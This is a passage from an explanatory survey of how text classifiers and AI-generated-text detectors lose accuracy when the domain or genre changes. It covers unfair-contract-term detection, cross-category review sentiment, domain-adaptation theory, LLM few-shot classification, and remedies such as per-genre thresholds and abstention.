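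Even within a single kind of legal text, a detector can have a high AUROC and still make many false accusations. The earlier invented detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 for human prose and 4 for machine prose, so its threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. For contracts, its scores might instead average 2 for human-written ones and 6.5 for machine-written ones.

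| | Ordinary prose | Contracts |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| False positive rate at 2.33 | 1% | 37% |

The detector separates the two classes slightly better on contracts than on prose because the gap between their scores is wider. But it flags more than a third of the human contracts because their scores are closer to a threshold that was set for prose. A higher threshold for contracts would correct this.

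C-HAT-Bench can't show whether this happens with its case documents. Yang and colleagues report accuracy and F1 at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but only as averages over all five domains. To find out how often a detector would wrongly flag human-written legal documents, you would need to set its threshold on another genre, keep it fixed, and count the human-written legal texts that score above it.

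### When is a contract term unfair?

Some classifiers are built to detect unfair contract terms, and their labels depend on the document a sentence comes from. Under a 1993 EU directive, a term that a consumer had no chance to negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. These terms are usually worded neutrally, so a sentiment classifier or a toxicity filter would be unlikely to flag them.

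CLAUDETTE, which Lippi, Pałka and colleagues described in 2019, searches the terms of service of online platforms for potentially unfair clauses. The researchers labelled the sentences of 50 such contracts, looking for eight kinds of clause, including limits on the company's liability, compulsory arbitration, and a right to change the contract or end it without the user's agreement. About 9% of the sentences contained a potentially unfair clause.

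Consider the sentence "We may close your account at any time without notice". Its label changes with the document, although its wording stays the same:

| Where the sentence appears | Potentially unfair term? |
|---|---|
| A consumer's contract with a social network | Yes |
| A contract between two companies | No, because the directive covers only consumers |
| A news report about the social network | No, because the report only quotes the term |
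| A judgment that strikes the term down | No, because the court only quotes the term |

This is concept shift, as when a threat of hell is abuse in a forum but doctrine in a sermon. A classifier would need the document as well as the sentence as input, and sometimes even the whole contract isn't enough. For example, a clause that sends all disputes to the courts of Dublin burdens a customer in Lisbon but not one in Dublin.

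Lippi and colleagues tested CLAUDETTE on one contract at a time after training it on others, and their best system had an F1 of about 0.8. This is a fair test of how well it works on another platform's terms, but it gives little evidence about tenancy agreements or insurance policies, because every contract in the collection belongs to the same genre. Companies may also copy each other's terms, so a "new" contract could contain clauses very similar to some in the training data.

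Label shift can also lower precision. If a classifier has 80% precision and 80% recall on these contracts, the same error rates would give it about 30% precision on documents where only 1% of sentences are positive.

Results on a different collection of consumer contracts are much lower. *AGB-DE* (Braun and Matthes, 2024) used 3,764 clauses from German consumer contracts, which legal experts had assessed. None of the models tested had an F1 above 0.54 for finding potentially void clauses. These scores don't measure how well CLAUDETTE transfers, because the language, labels and models all differed. A direct test would apply one trained classifier to platform terms and to another kind of consumer contract, with the same experts labelling both by the same definition.

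## What have product reviews taught about transfer between kinds of text?

Researchers have run direct transfer tests on product reviews for almost twenty years, because customers' ratings of one to five stars serve as labels and nobody has to hire annotators. Shops also sort reviews by product category, so a researcher can train a sentiment classifier on one category and test it on another. Most of these tests therefore measure a change of product within a single genre. Classifiers can lose several points of accuracy from this change, but the tests give much less evidence about a move from reviews to news, sermons or contracts.

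### Four Amazon categories

*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) introduced the best-known collection, which contains Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Reviews with more than three stars count as positive and those with fewer as negative, while three-star reviews are left out as ambiguous. Each category has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative labelled reviews. Researchers usually train a classifier on 1,600 reviews from one category and test it on 400 from another, as in *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2018). The four categories give 12 such pairs, counting each direction separately.

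A new product category can cause two kinds of error. The first comes from unfamiliar vocabulary. *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation* (2018) gives the examples "well-written", which people say about books, and "reliable", which they say about electronics. A classifier trained on book reviews may never have seen a labelled review containing "reliable".

The second comes from familiar words whose polarity changes. "The plot is very predictable" is a complaint, but predictable brakes are a good thing. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011), in *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces*, use a phrase like the first as an example from book reviews. Such reversals may not matter much in practice. Mansour, Refaei and colleagues (2013), in *Revisiting The Old Kitchen Sink*, studied 27 domains and concluded that the evidence for them was only anecdotal. Nearly all of those domains consisted of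 reviews, so the finding may not hold for a change of genre.

### Structural correspondence learning

Blitzer and colleagues tried to solve the vocabulary problem with structural correspondence learning (SCL), a method that Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006), in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, had introduced a year earlier. It needs labelled reviews from the source category, where the classifier learns, but only unlabelled ones from the target category, where it will work. The method has four steps:

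1. Choose pivots, which are words that occur often in both categories. A version called SCL-MI also requires a pivot to predict the star label well in the source category. "Excellent" would qualify, but "the" would not.
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier to predict from the other words in a review whether the pivot occurs. This step can use unlabelled reviews from both categories.
3. Put the weights of all these classifiers into a matrix, and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in it.
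4. Add each review's position along these directions to its ordinary word features, and train the sentiment classifier on the labelled source reviews.

Here is an invented example with two pivots and four other words. The last column gives each word's value on the main direction.

| Word | Weight for "excellent" | Weight for "terrible" | Main direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gripping | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
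| reliable | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| hackneyed | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| defective | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The classifier learns from labelled book reviews that a high value on this direction goes with a favourable review. It then treats "reliable" as favourable too, because the word tends to appear in the same reviews as "excellent".

SCL assumes that pivots keep their meaning. That is reasonable for reviews of books and blenders, but it can fail when the genre changes. Deuteronomy, in the King James Bible, uses both "mighty" and "terrible" to praise God. If "terrible" were a pivot, SCL would treat it as negative and pass that mistake on to the words around it.

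According to *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, the improved method reduced the error due to changing category by 46% compared with a supervised baseline and by 30% compared with the original SCL. The table shows the accuracy Mansour and colleagues report for each target category. They trained the in-category and pooled classifiers themselves and took the SCL results from the 2007 paper.

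| Training | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same category | 81.5% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% | 83.1% |
| One other category, with SCL | 72.8% | 74.6% | 78.4% | 80.8% | 76.7% |
| One other category, with SCL-MI | 74.6% | 76.3% | 78.9% | 82.1% | 78.0% |
| Three other categories pooled | 79.0% | 82.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 80.3% |

Even with SCL-MI, accuracy is about five points lower than with training data from the same category. It drops most for books and DVDs and least for kitchen appliances. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since an accuracy of 80% on 400 reviews has a standard error of two points. The pooled classifier also had more training data than SCL, so its higher mean doesn't show that SCL is useless.

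Researchers continued to use pivots after moving to neural networks. *PERL* (2020) combined pivots with a pretrained language model and did better than strong baselines across 22 pairs of source and target domains.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

What does a low error in one domain imply about another? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave an answer for any classifier $h$ from a chosen family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers:

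$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates in the source and target domains. The middle term, half the divergence, measures how much the texts differ in ways that this family of classifiers can detect. Two classifiers in the family may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the term equals the largest such difference across all pairs.

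The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\left[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\right]$$

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. In the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three limits gives the bound.

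Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate on book reviews, half the divergence between books and kitchen appliances is 0.05, and the best joint classifier is wrong on 2% of book reviews and 4% of kitchen reviews. The first classifier's error on kitchen reviews is then at most 10 + 5 + 6 = 21%, and it could be much lower.

### The proxy A-distance

Nobody can check every pair of classifiers, so researchers usually estimate a simpler quantity. They train a domain classifier, which has to say which domain a text came from, and convert its error rate $e$ into the proxy A-distance:

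$$\hat d_A=2(1-2e)$$

If the domain classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the distance is $2(1-0.2)=1.6$. If it is wrong 40% of the time, the distance is $2(1-0.8)=0.4$. The distance is 0 when the classifier only guesses and 2 when it makes no errors.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the procedure for Amazon reviews. The researchers mixed texts from two categories and split them in half at random. They trained several linear classifiers on one half, measured their errors on the other, and used the lowest error. Using the same half to choose the best classifier and to report its error makes the categories look slightly further apart than they are. Measuring the chosen classifier's error on a third set of texts would avoid this.

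The distance can be a useful warning of lost accuracy. Ben-David and colleagues found that a similar measure correlated well with the loss in accuracy when a classifier was trained on one product category and tested on another. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits* (2020) trained and tested classifiers on every pair of its domains, and most of the distance measures it compared also correlated with performance. But *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020) notes that no particular value marks the point where two datasets become too different.

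Ben-David and colleagues also derived how much weight to give a few labelled texts from the target domain relative to the source texts. With settings close to those of their review experiments, the formula puts all the weight on the target data once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews, however many source reviews are available. That number comes from an approximation, but in their tests on clothing reviews, adding reviews of other products also stopped helping once there were enough clothing reviews.

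### What the bound cannot promise

The bound is often too loose to be informative. If we use a proxy distance of 1.6 as the divergence, it adds 0.8 to the right-hand side, so the bound allows an error rate above 80%. Guessing on balanced classes gives an error rate of 50%. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their review data were much too small for meaningful numerical bounds, so they compared the shapes of the predicted and measured error curves.

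Using the proxy distance also weakens the guarantee. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error only when the calculation uses the full divergence or something larger. The estimate from a domain classifier can be smaller, so the result may not be an upper limit.

The most serious gap is $\lambda$, because measuring it requires labels from the target domain. Suppose a program reduces every text to one yes-or-no feature, and half the texts in each domain have a "yes". The texts with a "yes" are exactly the favourable ones in the source domain and exactly the unfavourable ones in the target domain. A domain classifier could only guess, so the proxy distance is 0. A sentiment classifier trained on the source makes no errors there but is wrong about every target text. The bound still holds because $\lambda$ is 1, but nobody could discover that value from unlabelled texts.

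This matters for methods designed to make domains look alike. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* trains a network to represent texts so that a domain classifier can't easily separate them, and it obtained the lowest proxy distances in its comparison on Amazon reviews. Lowering the distance can help if $\lambda$ stays small, but it isn't necessary for better transfer. *Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) found that its method worked well on every dataset, although the distance rose on some and fell on others.

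The proxy distance is even less informative for a large change of genre. A simple classifier could probably separate reviews from contracts almost perfectly by words such as "hereinafter", so their distance would be close to 2. The same would be true of reviews and sermons. A distance that large confirms that the texts are different, but it doesn't show whether a sentiment classifier's errors will double or stay the same.

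### A new product or a new genre?

Ben-David and colleagues ignored $\lambda$ in their experiments because they expected one classifier to work well on all reviews. It would give positive words positive weights and negative words negative weights, whatever the product. A book review and a blender review both evaluate a product for a possible buyer, so "positive" means much the same in each.

A change of genre can remove that common purpose. A news report of an earthquake is full of distressing words but may express no opinion. A sermon about hope can describe suffering at length. A software licence mentions defects to limit the company's liability. A researcher has to decide what "positive" means for these texts before measuring accuracy on them.

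Mansour and colleagues included both kinds of change in one study. Their 27 domains were 25 Amazon categories, plus hotel reviews and tweets. They trained one classifier on 26 domains and tested it on the remaining one, then compared it with a classifier trained on the test domain. The table shows accuracy for six of the review domains.

| Test domain | Trained on same domain | Trained on the other 26 |
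|---|---:|---:|
| Books | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| DVDs | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| Electronics | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| Kitchen and housewares | 93.3% | 92.0% |
| Computer and video games | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| Hotels | 95.2% | 96.0% |

With such varied training data, accuracy usually fell only a little on reviews of a new product. Hotels are a good test of this because they are services and their reviews came from a different source. But the classifier had still learned from 25 other collections of reviews.

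Tweets are the only new genre in the study. They are not among the six domains where Mansour and colleagues say the pooled classifier was not close to the in-domain one, but that is weak evidence that the change of genre was harmless. The six include beauty products, where the two accuracies differ by only 0.1 points, so the list is a poor guide to the size of the losses. The tweets also had a different kind of label, because other researchers had annotated them for emotions. Mansour and colleagues counted joviality and serenity as positive and fatigue, hostility and sadness as negative. "Exhausted after the best day ever" could count as negative for fatigue, although it would be praise in a theme park review.

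A researcher could separate the effect of a new subject from the effect of a new kind of text by training on book reviews and testing on blender reviews, then on tweets and news articles about books. The same annotators would have to answer the same question about every text. In the earlier detector test, holding out Yelp reviews lowered the score by only two points, but those labels recorded who wrote a text, not whether the writer liked something.

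These results come mostly from linear classifiers and small neural networks, so we can't infer from their accuracy losses how large language models of 2025 and 2026 would perform. The four-category collection has been public since 2007, and a current model's pretraining data probably includes many kitchen reviews. It may even include the test reviews with their star ratings. If we then trained the model further on book reviews and tested it on kitchen reviews, the category would not really be unseen, and a high score would be little evidence of how the model would perform on an unfamiliar genre.

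### WILDS-Amazon and the change of reviewer

A classifier can also fail on new reviewers. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark of distribution shifts that includes Amazon reviews. The task is to predict a review's rating from one to five stars, and each reviewer counts as a separate domain. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) lists about a million reviews by 5,008 people in the main training set and 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others in the main test set.

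In Biber and Conrad's terms, this is closer to a change of style than of genre. Reviewers also use the stars differently. One person may give "Works fine" three stars and another five, which amounts to concept shift between people.

An average over all reviews could hide low accuracy for some reviewers, so the benchmark calculates accuracy for each reviewer and reports the 10th percentile. If that figure is 55%, the classifier is less than 55% accurate for roughly one reviewer in ten.

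Part of the gap between this figure and the average is due to chance. The test set has an average of 75 reviews per person. If the classifier's true accuracy were 70% for every reviewer, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 63%. To estimate how much accuracy really varies between reviewers, you would have to compare the observed figure with that baseline.

*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) tested Fish, a training method that favours changes to the network that help several domains at once. On WILDS-Amazon, Fish had a lower average accuracy than ordinary training but matched it at the 10th percentile. It did better there than the other specialised methods in the comparison.

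### What star ratings hide

Favourable reviews greatly outnumber unfavourable ones in many shops, while the usual benchmarks contain equal numbers of each. Mansour and colleagues had 1,575 reviews of gourmet food, but their balanced set of one-star and five-star reviews contained only 416. This suggests that the rarer rating, presumably one star, accounted for about 208 reviews, or 13%. Moving a classifier from a balanced benchmark to a shop where most reviews are favourable causes the label shift described earlier, so its precision on unfavourable reviews would fall.

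Accuracy also depends on which star ratings are included. For their 27-domain test, Mansour and colleagues used only one-star and five-star reviews. On books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products, their in-category classifiers averaged 91% accuracy, compared with 83% on the 2007 collection, which also includes two-star and four-star reviews. The collections may differ in other ways, but the clearer opinions in one-star and five-star reviews probably explain much of the improvement. The eight-point difference is larger than the five-point loss from changing category with SCL-MI.

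Studies also disagree about how to treat three-star reviews. Most discard them, but *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) counts them as negative. A deployed classifier has to handle these reviews, so a benchmark without them leaves out some of the hardest cases.

Even a one-star or five-star review may contain several opinions, but its rating applies to the whole review. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, a customer loves how a deep fryer cooks but is returning it because the lid won't stay closed. The review counts as negative, although its first opinion is praise. Täckström and McDonald, in *sentence-sentiment-data*, provide 294 product reviews with a label for every sentence, so researchers can check whether a classifier detects changes of opinion within a review.

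Other reviewers express their opinion mainly by telling a story. In another of the examples, a customer reviewing a device that stops dogs barking describes how a neighbour's "four little yippers" antagonised the family dog, and ends by reporting that the barking and fighting have stopped. The review is favourable, but apart from one "love", many of its strongest words describe conflict. A classifier that counts words could easily mistake it for a complaint, because the praise comes from how the story ends. Such errors may be rare on reviews but much more common on stories and sermons, where people seldom say outright whether they would recommend something.

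## Do larger models and more varied training data solve the problem?

Both help, but neither has eliminated the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar texts. Larger models still depend heavily on the examples they learn from. The best evidence for varied training data comes from tests where the training data included every kind of text in the test set. Results are much worse when a kind is missing.

### Large language models with examples in the prompt

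A large language model can classify a new text without further training, using a few labelled examples in the prompt. In *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) tested what happens when the examples and the new text are from different domains. By "domain" they mean topic, so the examples might be about travel and the new text about history.

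In one task, the model had to tell two genres apart, such as news and reviews. In the other, it had to tell human texts from imitations by Claude 3 Sonnet. Each prompt had five examples. The basic prompt didn't specify which features to use, while the detailed prompt listed some, such as tone and sentence structure, and excluded topic and length. The table shows accuracy for some of the models.

| Task and model | Same topic, basic prompt | Other topics, basic prompt | Other topics, detailed prompt |
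|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Genre, GPT-4o | 90.4% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Genre, Claude 3 Opus | 85.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Genre, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 82.0% |
| Genre, GPT-3.5 | 71.2% | 60.8% | 63.2% |
| AI text, GPT-4o | 82.8% | 65.2% | 85.2% |
| AI text, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.6% | 73.2% | 82.0% |
| AI text, GPT-3.5 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 66.0% |

GPT-4o was the best model at recognising genres when given same-topic examples, but it also lost the most accuracy when the topic changed. The detailed instructions recovered a third of that loss. BERT, trained on equally few examples about other topics, was 64.4% accurate. GPT-4o was more accurate than BERT, but still far less accurate than it had been with same-topic examples.

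In AI-text detection, the detailed prompt seems to close GPT-4o's gap completely, but Roussinov and colleagues report no results for that prompt with same-topic examples. The instructions may also improve detection with same-topic examples, in which case some of the gap would remain. Each figure comes from about 250 test texts, so the differences are also uncertain by a few points.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may have smaller gaps. The study also tests only changes of topic, so it is indirect evidence about changes of genre.

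### Authorship verification across genres

*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that changes the genre itself and uses a much newer model. The task is authorship verification, deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. The texts are stories, reviews and forum posts collected from a German fan fiction site where many people write in more than one of these genres. No author appears in both the training and the test data.

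A large model can still lose accuracy when the genre changes. In a comparison of three systems, the best was Gemma 4, a language model with 31 billion parameters, fine-tuned on pairs of texts. On pairs of reviews, its F1 was 0.89 after training on reviews, but about 0.2 lower after training on stories or forum posts.

Mixed training data reduced the problem. The researchers built a mixed dataset of 30,000 pairs drawn evenly from six others, three that paired texts from the same genre and three that paired texts from different genres. They trained Gemma on the pairs from 80% of the authors and kept the rest for validation and testing. This model beat those trained specifically on each cross-genre combination. For pairs of a review and a forum post, its F1 was 0.77, almost as high as the best result for pairs of forum posts (0.78). Before that split, the mixed dataset would have had only about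 5,000 review–forum pairs, compared with 18,490 in the specialised dataset.

Mixed training no longer helped when Kiefer and colleagues made every text 500 words long and cut each dataset to 3,640 pairs. F1 was then 0.67 or 0.68 on all three cross-genre combinations. They attribute the lower scores to the smaller training sets. That fits the review–forum result, since those texts had averaged only 179 words and making them longer should usually have made authorship easier to judge. Dividing 3,640 pairs among six kinds of pair leaves at most about 600 of each for training, which may be too few for Gemma to learn from.

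The loss across genres can also be small. On an English benchmark of news articles and tweets, Gemma had an F1 of 0.86 on article–tweet pairs after training only on pairs of tweets. Training on article–tweet pairs raised this to 0.87.

### A strong detector on unseen domains

The results for AI-text detection are less encouraging. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, first showed that an ordinary RoBERTa, trained on a benchmark's own data, matches or beats most of the specialised detectors proposed for four benchmarks. On MAGE, the ten-domain collection described earlier, RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.982 and found 80% of the machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

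They then trained it on nine of the domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. Mean AUROC fell to 0.934, and recall at a 1% false positive rate fell to 59%. The scores were much worse than these figures suggest, because 3,019 of 5,000 human texts from unseen domains (60.4%) received a machine probability of at least 0.95.

Neither AUROC nor recall at a 1% false positive rate reflects these false positives. AUROC measures only ranking, and the researchers set the threshold for the recall figure using human texts from the held-out domain. A user who kept the old threshold would have got about 69% accuracy. With an AUROC of 0.934, the best threshold would give about 86%, if the scores could be converted to normal distributions with equal spread. Much of the failure was therefore a shift in scores, as in El Attar and colleagues' test.

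RoBERTa was no more robust than a much simpler linear classifier, which had a mean AUROC of .964 on held-out domains in an extended version of MAGE. The two also struggled with different domains. XSum news was the hardest for RoBERTa, with a recall of 27% at a 1% false positive rate, but the linear classifier lost fewer than four points of macro F1 on it. We therefore can't predict how hard a new domain will be without considering the detector.

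#### Does pooling more benchmarks help?

Shen and colleagues also trained models on three benchmarks together and tested them on the fourth. The table compares the AUROC of the larger RoBERTa trained on all three with that of the best RoBERTa trained on just one of them.

| Held-out benchmark | Trained on the same benchmark | Best single other benchmark | Other three pooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
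| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MAGE (ten domains) | 0.982 | 0.605 | 0.610 |
| FAID (mostly academic writing) | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE (five domains) | 0.976 | 0.828 | 0.868 |

Pooling helped noticeably on MIRAGE but made results worse on FAID. On MAGE, neither approach was much better than guessing. The comparison unfairly favors the single-benchmark column, because nobody could know in advance which benchmark would transfer best. Even so, a pool of more than 400,000 available texts did not produce a detector that worked everywhere. The generators changed along with the domains, so genre accounts for only part of these losses.

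### Why did varied data help in one study and not the other?

The studies differ mainly in whether the training data covered the test material. Gemma's mixed training data contained every combination of genres in the authorship test, while Shen and colleagues deliberately left out the domain or benchmark they tested on. The authorship result shows that training on several genres together can work better than training on one combination, but it doesn't show that Gemma would work well on sermons after training on stories, reviews and forum posts.

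The tasks also differ, because an authorship verifier has two texts to compare and an AI-text detector has only one. In the German benchmark, same-author and different-author pairs contain the same combinations of genres, so a verifier can't get the answer from genre alone. A detector has to judge whether a text's features are unusual for a human writer, which depends on how people normally write in that genre.

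Finally, the two studies use different standards for success. An F1 of 0.77 on balanced pairs means that roughly one answer in four is wrong. That may be good for authorship research, but it would be useless for a detector that has to keep false accusations below 1%.

### Six remedies

The remedies address different failures, so before choosing one, it helps to check whether the new genre has shifted the scores or reduced the separation between the classes.

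| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-genre training | Genre shortcuts and lost separation | Labelled texts of both classes in each genre | Collecting and labelling them |
| Parallel rewrites | Shortcuts based on register | Rewrites that keep the correct label | Generating and checking them |
| Handcrafted features | Lost separation | Features that work in the new genre | Extra processing and possible measurement errors |
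| Generative classifier | Shortcuts, according to its advocates | A model of the texts in each class | A separate calculation for every label |
| Threshold per genre | Shifted scores | Known negative texts from each genre | Identifying the genre and maintaining the thresholds |
| Abstention | Confident errors on unfamiliar texts | A measure of unfamiliarity | Human review, or texts left without a label |

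### Mixed-genre training and small target samples

Adding a genre to the training data works best if the added texts include both classes. If a developer adds 1,000 human poems and no machine-generated ones, a detector of machine-generated text can learn to label every poem as human. That would reduce false positives on poetry, but it would also reduce recall on machine-generated poems to zero.

Training on labeled examples from the target domain can help a lot. In one test, Shen and colleagues used RoBERTa to classify texts as human, machine or mixed. After training on academic writing, it was 72.7% accurate on essays from the IELTS English exam. Further training on a separate set of these essays raised accuracy to 91.5%.

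They also tried to make do with 20 labelled texts per new domain, ten from each class. They first trained the detector on many small adaptation tasks, so that it could adjust to a new domain in a few steps. On the held-out MAGE domains, this raised average recall at a 1% false positive rate from 59% to 62.5%. Combining the adapted detector with the original one raised it to 69%. The combined score is

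$$\hat p=w\,p_{\text{original}}+(1-w)\,p_{\text{adapted}},\qquad w=2\,|p_{\text{original}}-0.5|$$

Combining the two detectors improves the ranking but hardly changes the confident errors. If the original detector gives a human text a score of 0.95 or more, $w$ is at least 0.9, so the combined score is at least 0.855 whatever score the adapted detector gives. All 3,019 human texts that were scored as almost certainly machine-written would still be false positives at a threshold of 0.5. The method also needs a new threshold and doubles the number of detectors to run.

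### Parallel rewrites

A developer can take a labelled text, rewrite it in several registers and give every version the same label. The kettle complaint could become four training examples, all labelled unfavourable. If each register is equally common in both classes, register no longer predicts the label.

Training data with varied styles can still give a classifier a shortcut if style predicts the label. To create such a shortcut, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite sentences from film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English while keeping the sentiment. In the most unbalanced training set, 90% of the favourable sentences were in slang and 90% of the unfavourable ones were Shakespearean. The researchers then assigned the styles at random in the test data and calculated accuracy for each combination of style and sentiment.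 BERT was only about 27% accurate on its worst combination, but its accuracy there was higher when the styles were more evenly balanced in training.

That result supports balancing registers, but it doesn't show whether adding rewrites to an ordinary training set improves accuracy on real sermons or poems. An earlier study by Roussinov and Sharoff used synthetic texts to help BERT-sized models recognise genres across topics, which reduced the gap by only two or three points.

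If a language model rewrites a human review as a sermon, keeping the "human" label trains an AI-text detector to classify machine writing as human. Human writers could produce the rewrites, but that is expensive. For toxicity filters, changing the genre may change the correct label, since a threat of hell might count as abuse in a forum post but not in a sermon.

### Handcrafted features

A transformer such as BERT learns its own features, which may depend on the vocabulary of the training genre. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) describes a detector that combines BERT's output with 30 calculated features, including measures of vocabulary, readability and punctuation. A small network sets the weight of each feature for each text.

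The researchers trained the detector on HC3 PLUS and, without changing its threshold, tested it on M4, a collection of texts from five English sources and eight generators. The features raised mean balanced accuracy, the average of recall on human and machine texts, from 79.6% to 81.9%. The largest gain was six points, on scientific abstracts.

A version using DeBERTa, a newer network, averaged 83.15% over five training runs. It scored the same with readability features alone, so most of the other features may add little. Its best configuration also flagged 44% of the human texts in another large collection. Readability formulas usually depend on sentence length, which a program can't measure reliably in unpunctuated verse.

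The useful features may change from one genre to another. Kiefer and colleagues measured how stable each feature of an author's writing is across genres:

$$\text{stability}=1-\frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}}{\sigma_{\text{between}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ is how much the feature varies across one author's genres, and $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is how much it varies between authors. A value near 1 means the feature identifies the author whatever the genre. They found 80% of the features had a positive value overall. But when they compared the 100 most stable features for two changes of genre, only 5% to 27% were the same.

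### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers estimate the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier estimates how probable the text would be under each label, and picks the label that gives the text the highest probability. Earlier work, mostly on images, suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts because they have to account for the whole input.

A shortcut can also have more influence when the model has to account for the whole text. Suppose a favourable review has ten archaic words, and each is 1.5 times as probable under the unfavourable label because of the training data. If the model treats words as independent, the ten words together favour that label by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. A word like "delightful" that favours the correct label by 20 to 1 would not outweigh them.

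Kasa and colleagues found this kind of failure in their rewritten film reviews. With the most unbalanced training set, a generative classifier based on GPT-2 was almost never right on its worst combination of style and sentiment, while BERT was right 27% of the time on its own worst combination. Because BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than the type of classifier, the researchers also compared two small networks of similar size on the same artificial data. The generative one again relied more on the shortcut.

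One compromise is to train the model to predict text but have it read the whole input before predicting the label. On online comments that mention demographic groups, a medium-sized GPT-2 trained this way was 52.9% accurate on its worst group, compared with 43.3% for a BERT of similar size and 27.1% for the fully generative version. But with pretrained models, BERT did better than this version of GPT-2. Generative classifiers are worth testing, but they won't protect accuracy in every case.

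### A threshold for each genre

The M4 results show why one threshold may not suit every kind of text. The table gives the false positive rates of two detectors without the extra features. Both were trained on HC3 PLUS, and each used one threshold throughout.

| Human texts from | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 51.6% |
| WikiHow | 6.6% | 49.2% |
| Reddit | 0.9% | 46.1% |
| arXiv abstracts | 41.5% | 0.0% |
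| Peer reviews | 0.0% | 0.7% |

BERT's threshold is far too low for abstracts, while RoBERTa's is too low for Wikipedia, WikiHow and Reddit. A correction therefore applies to only one detector and one genre, and has to be recalculated if the detector changes. These figures don't show how many machine-written texts a higher threshold would miss.

You can set an AI-text detector's threshold for a genre using only human texts from that genre. To aim for a false positive rate of 1% on poems, you could score 1,000 human poems and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The true rate on similar poems would then usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With only 100 poems, you could use the highest score, but there would be about a 5% chance that the true rate was above 3%.

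This works only if the sample resembles the poems the detector will receive. A threshold based on Victorian sonnets may be wrong for song lyrics. If a program assigns the genres, the detector will also apply the wrong threshold to some of the texts that the program mislabels.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar texts

A classifier can also decline to label a text that is too different from its training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of difference. Background shift is a change in features that don't determine the label, such as source or style. In semantic shift, the text belongs to a class that was absent from training. Giving a poem to an AI-text detector trained on news is mainly background shift, because the possible labels are still "human" and "machine".

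They compared two ways of detecting these shifts. Calibration methods abstain when the classifier's highest class probability is low. Density methods abstain when a language model gives the text a low probability compared with the training texts. Across 14 pairs of datasets, density methods were better at detecting background shift, and calibration methods were better at detecting semantic shift.

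A likely reason is that the two methods respond to different words. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may label a restaurant review with high confidence because it contains "awful", while a language model would assign low probability to "waiter" and "menu". If the training classes are computing and politics, the classifier may have low confidence on a sports post, but the post's style could be so similar to the training data that the language model gives it a nearly normal probability.

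*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) tested eight methods that use an existing RoBERTa classifier to tell unfamiliar texts from familiar ones. The table shows mean AUROC, calculated from the paper's results on six pairs of datasets for each kind of shift.

| Method | Semantic shift | Background shift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest class probability | 93.0% | 81.9% |
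| Energy (based on the classifier's raw outputs) | 95.7% | 81.3% |
| Nearest neighbours (distance from training texts) | 96.6% | 92.3% |
| ViM (combines internal features and outputs) | 98.1% | 91.2% |

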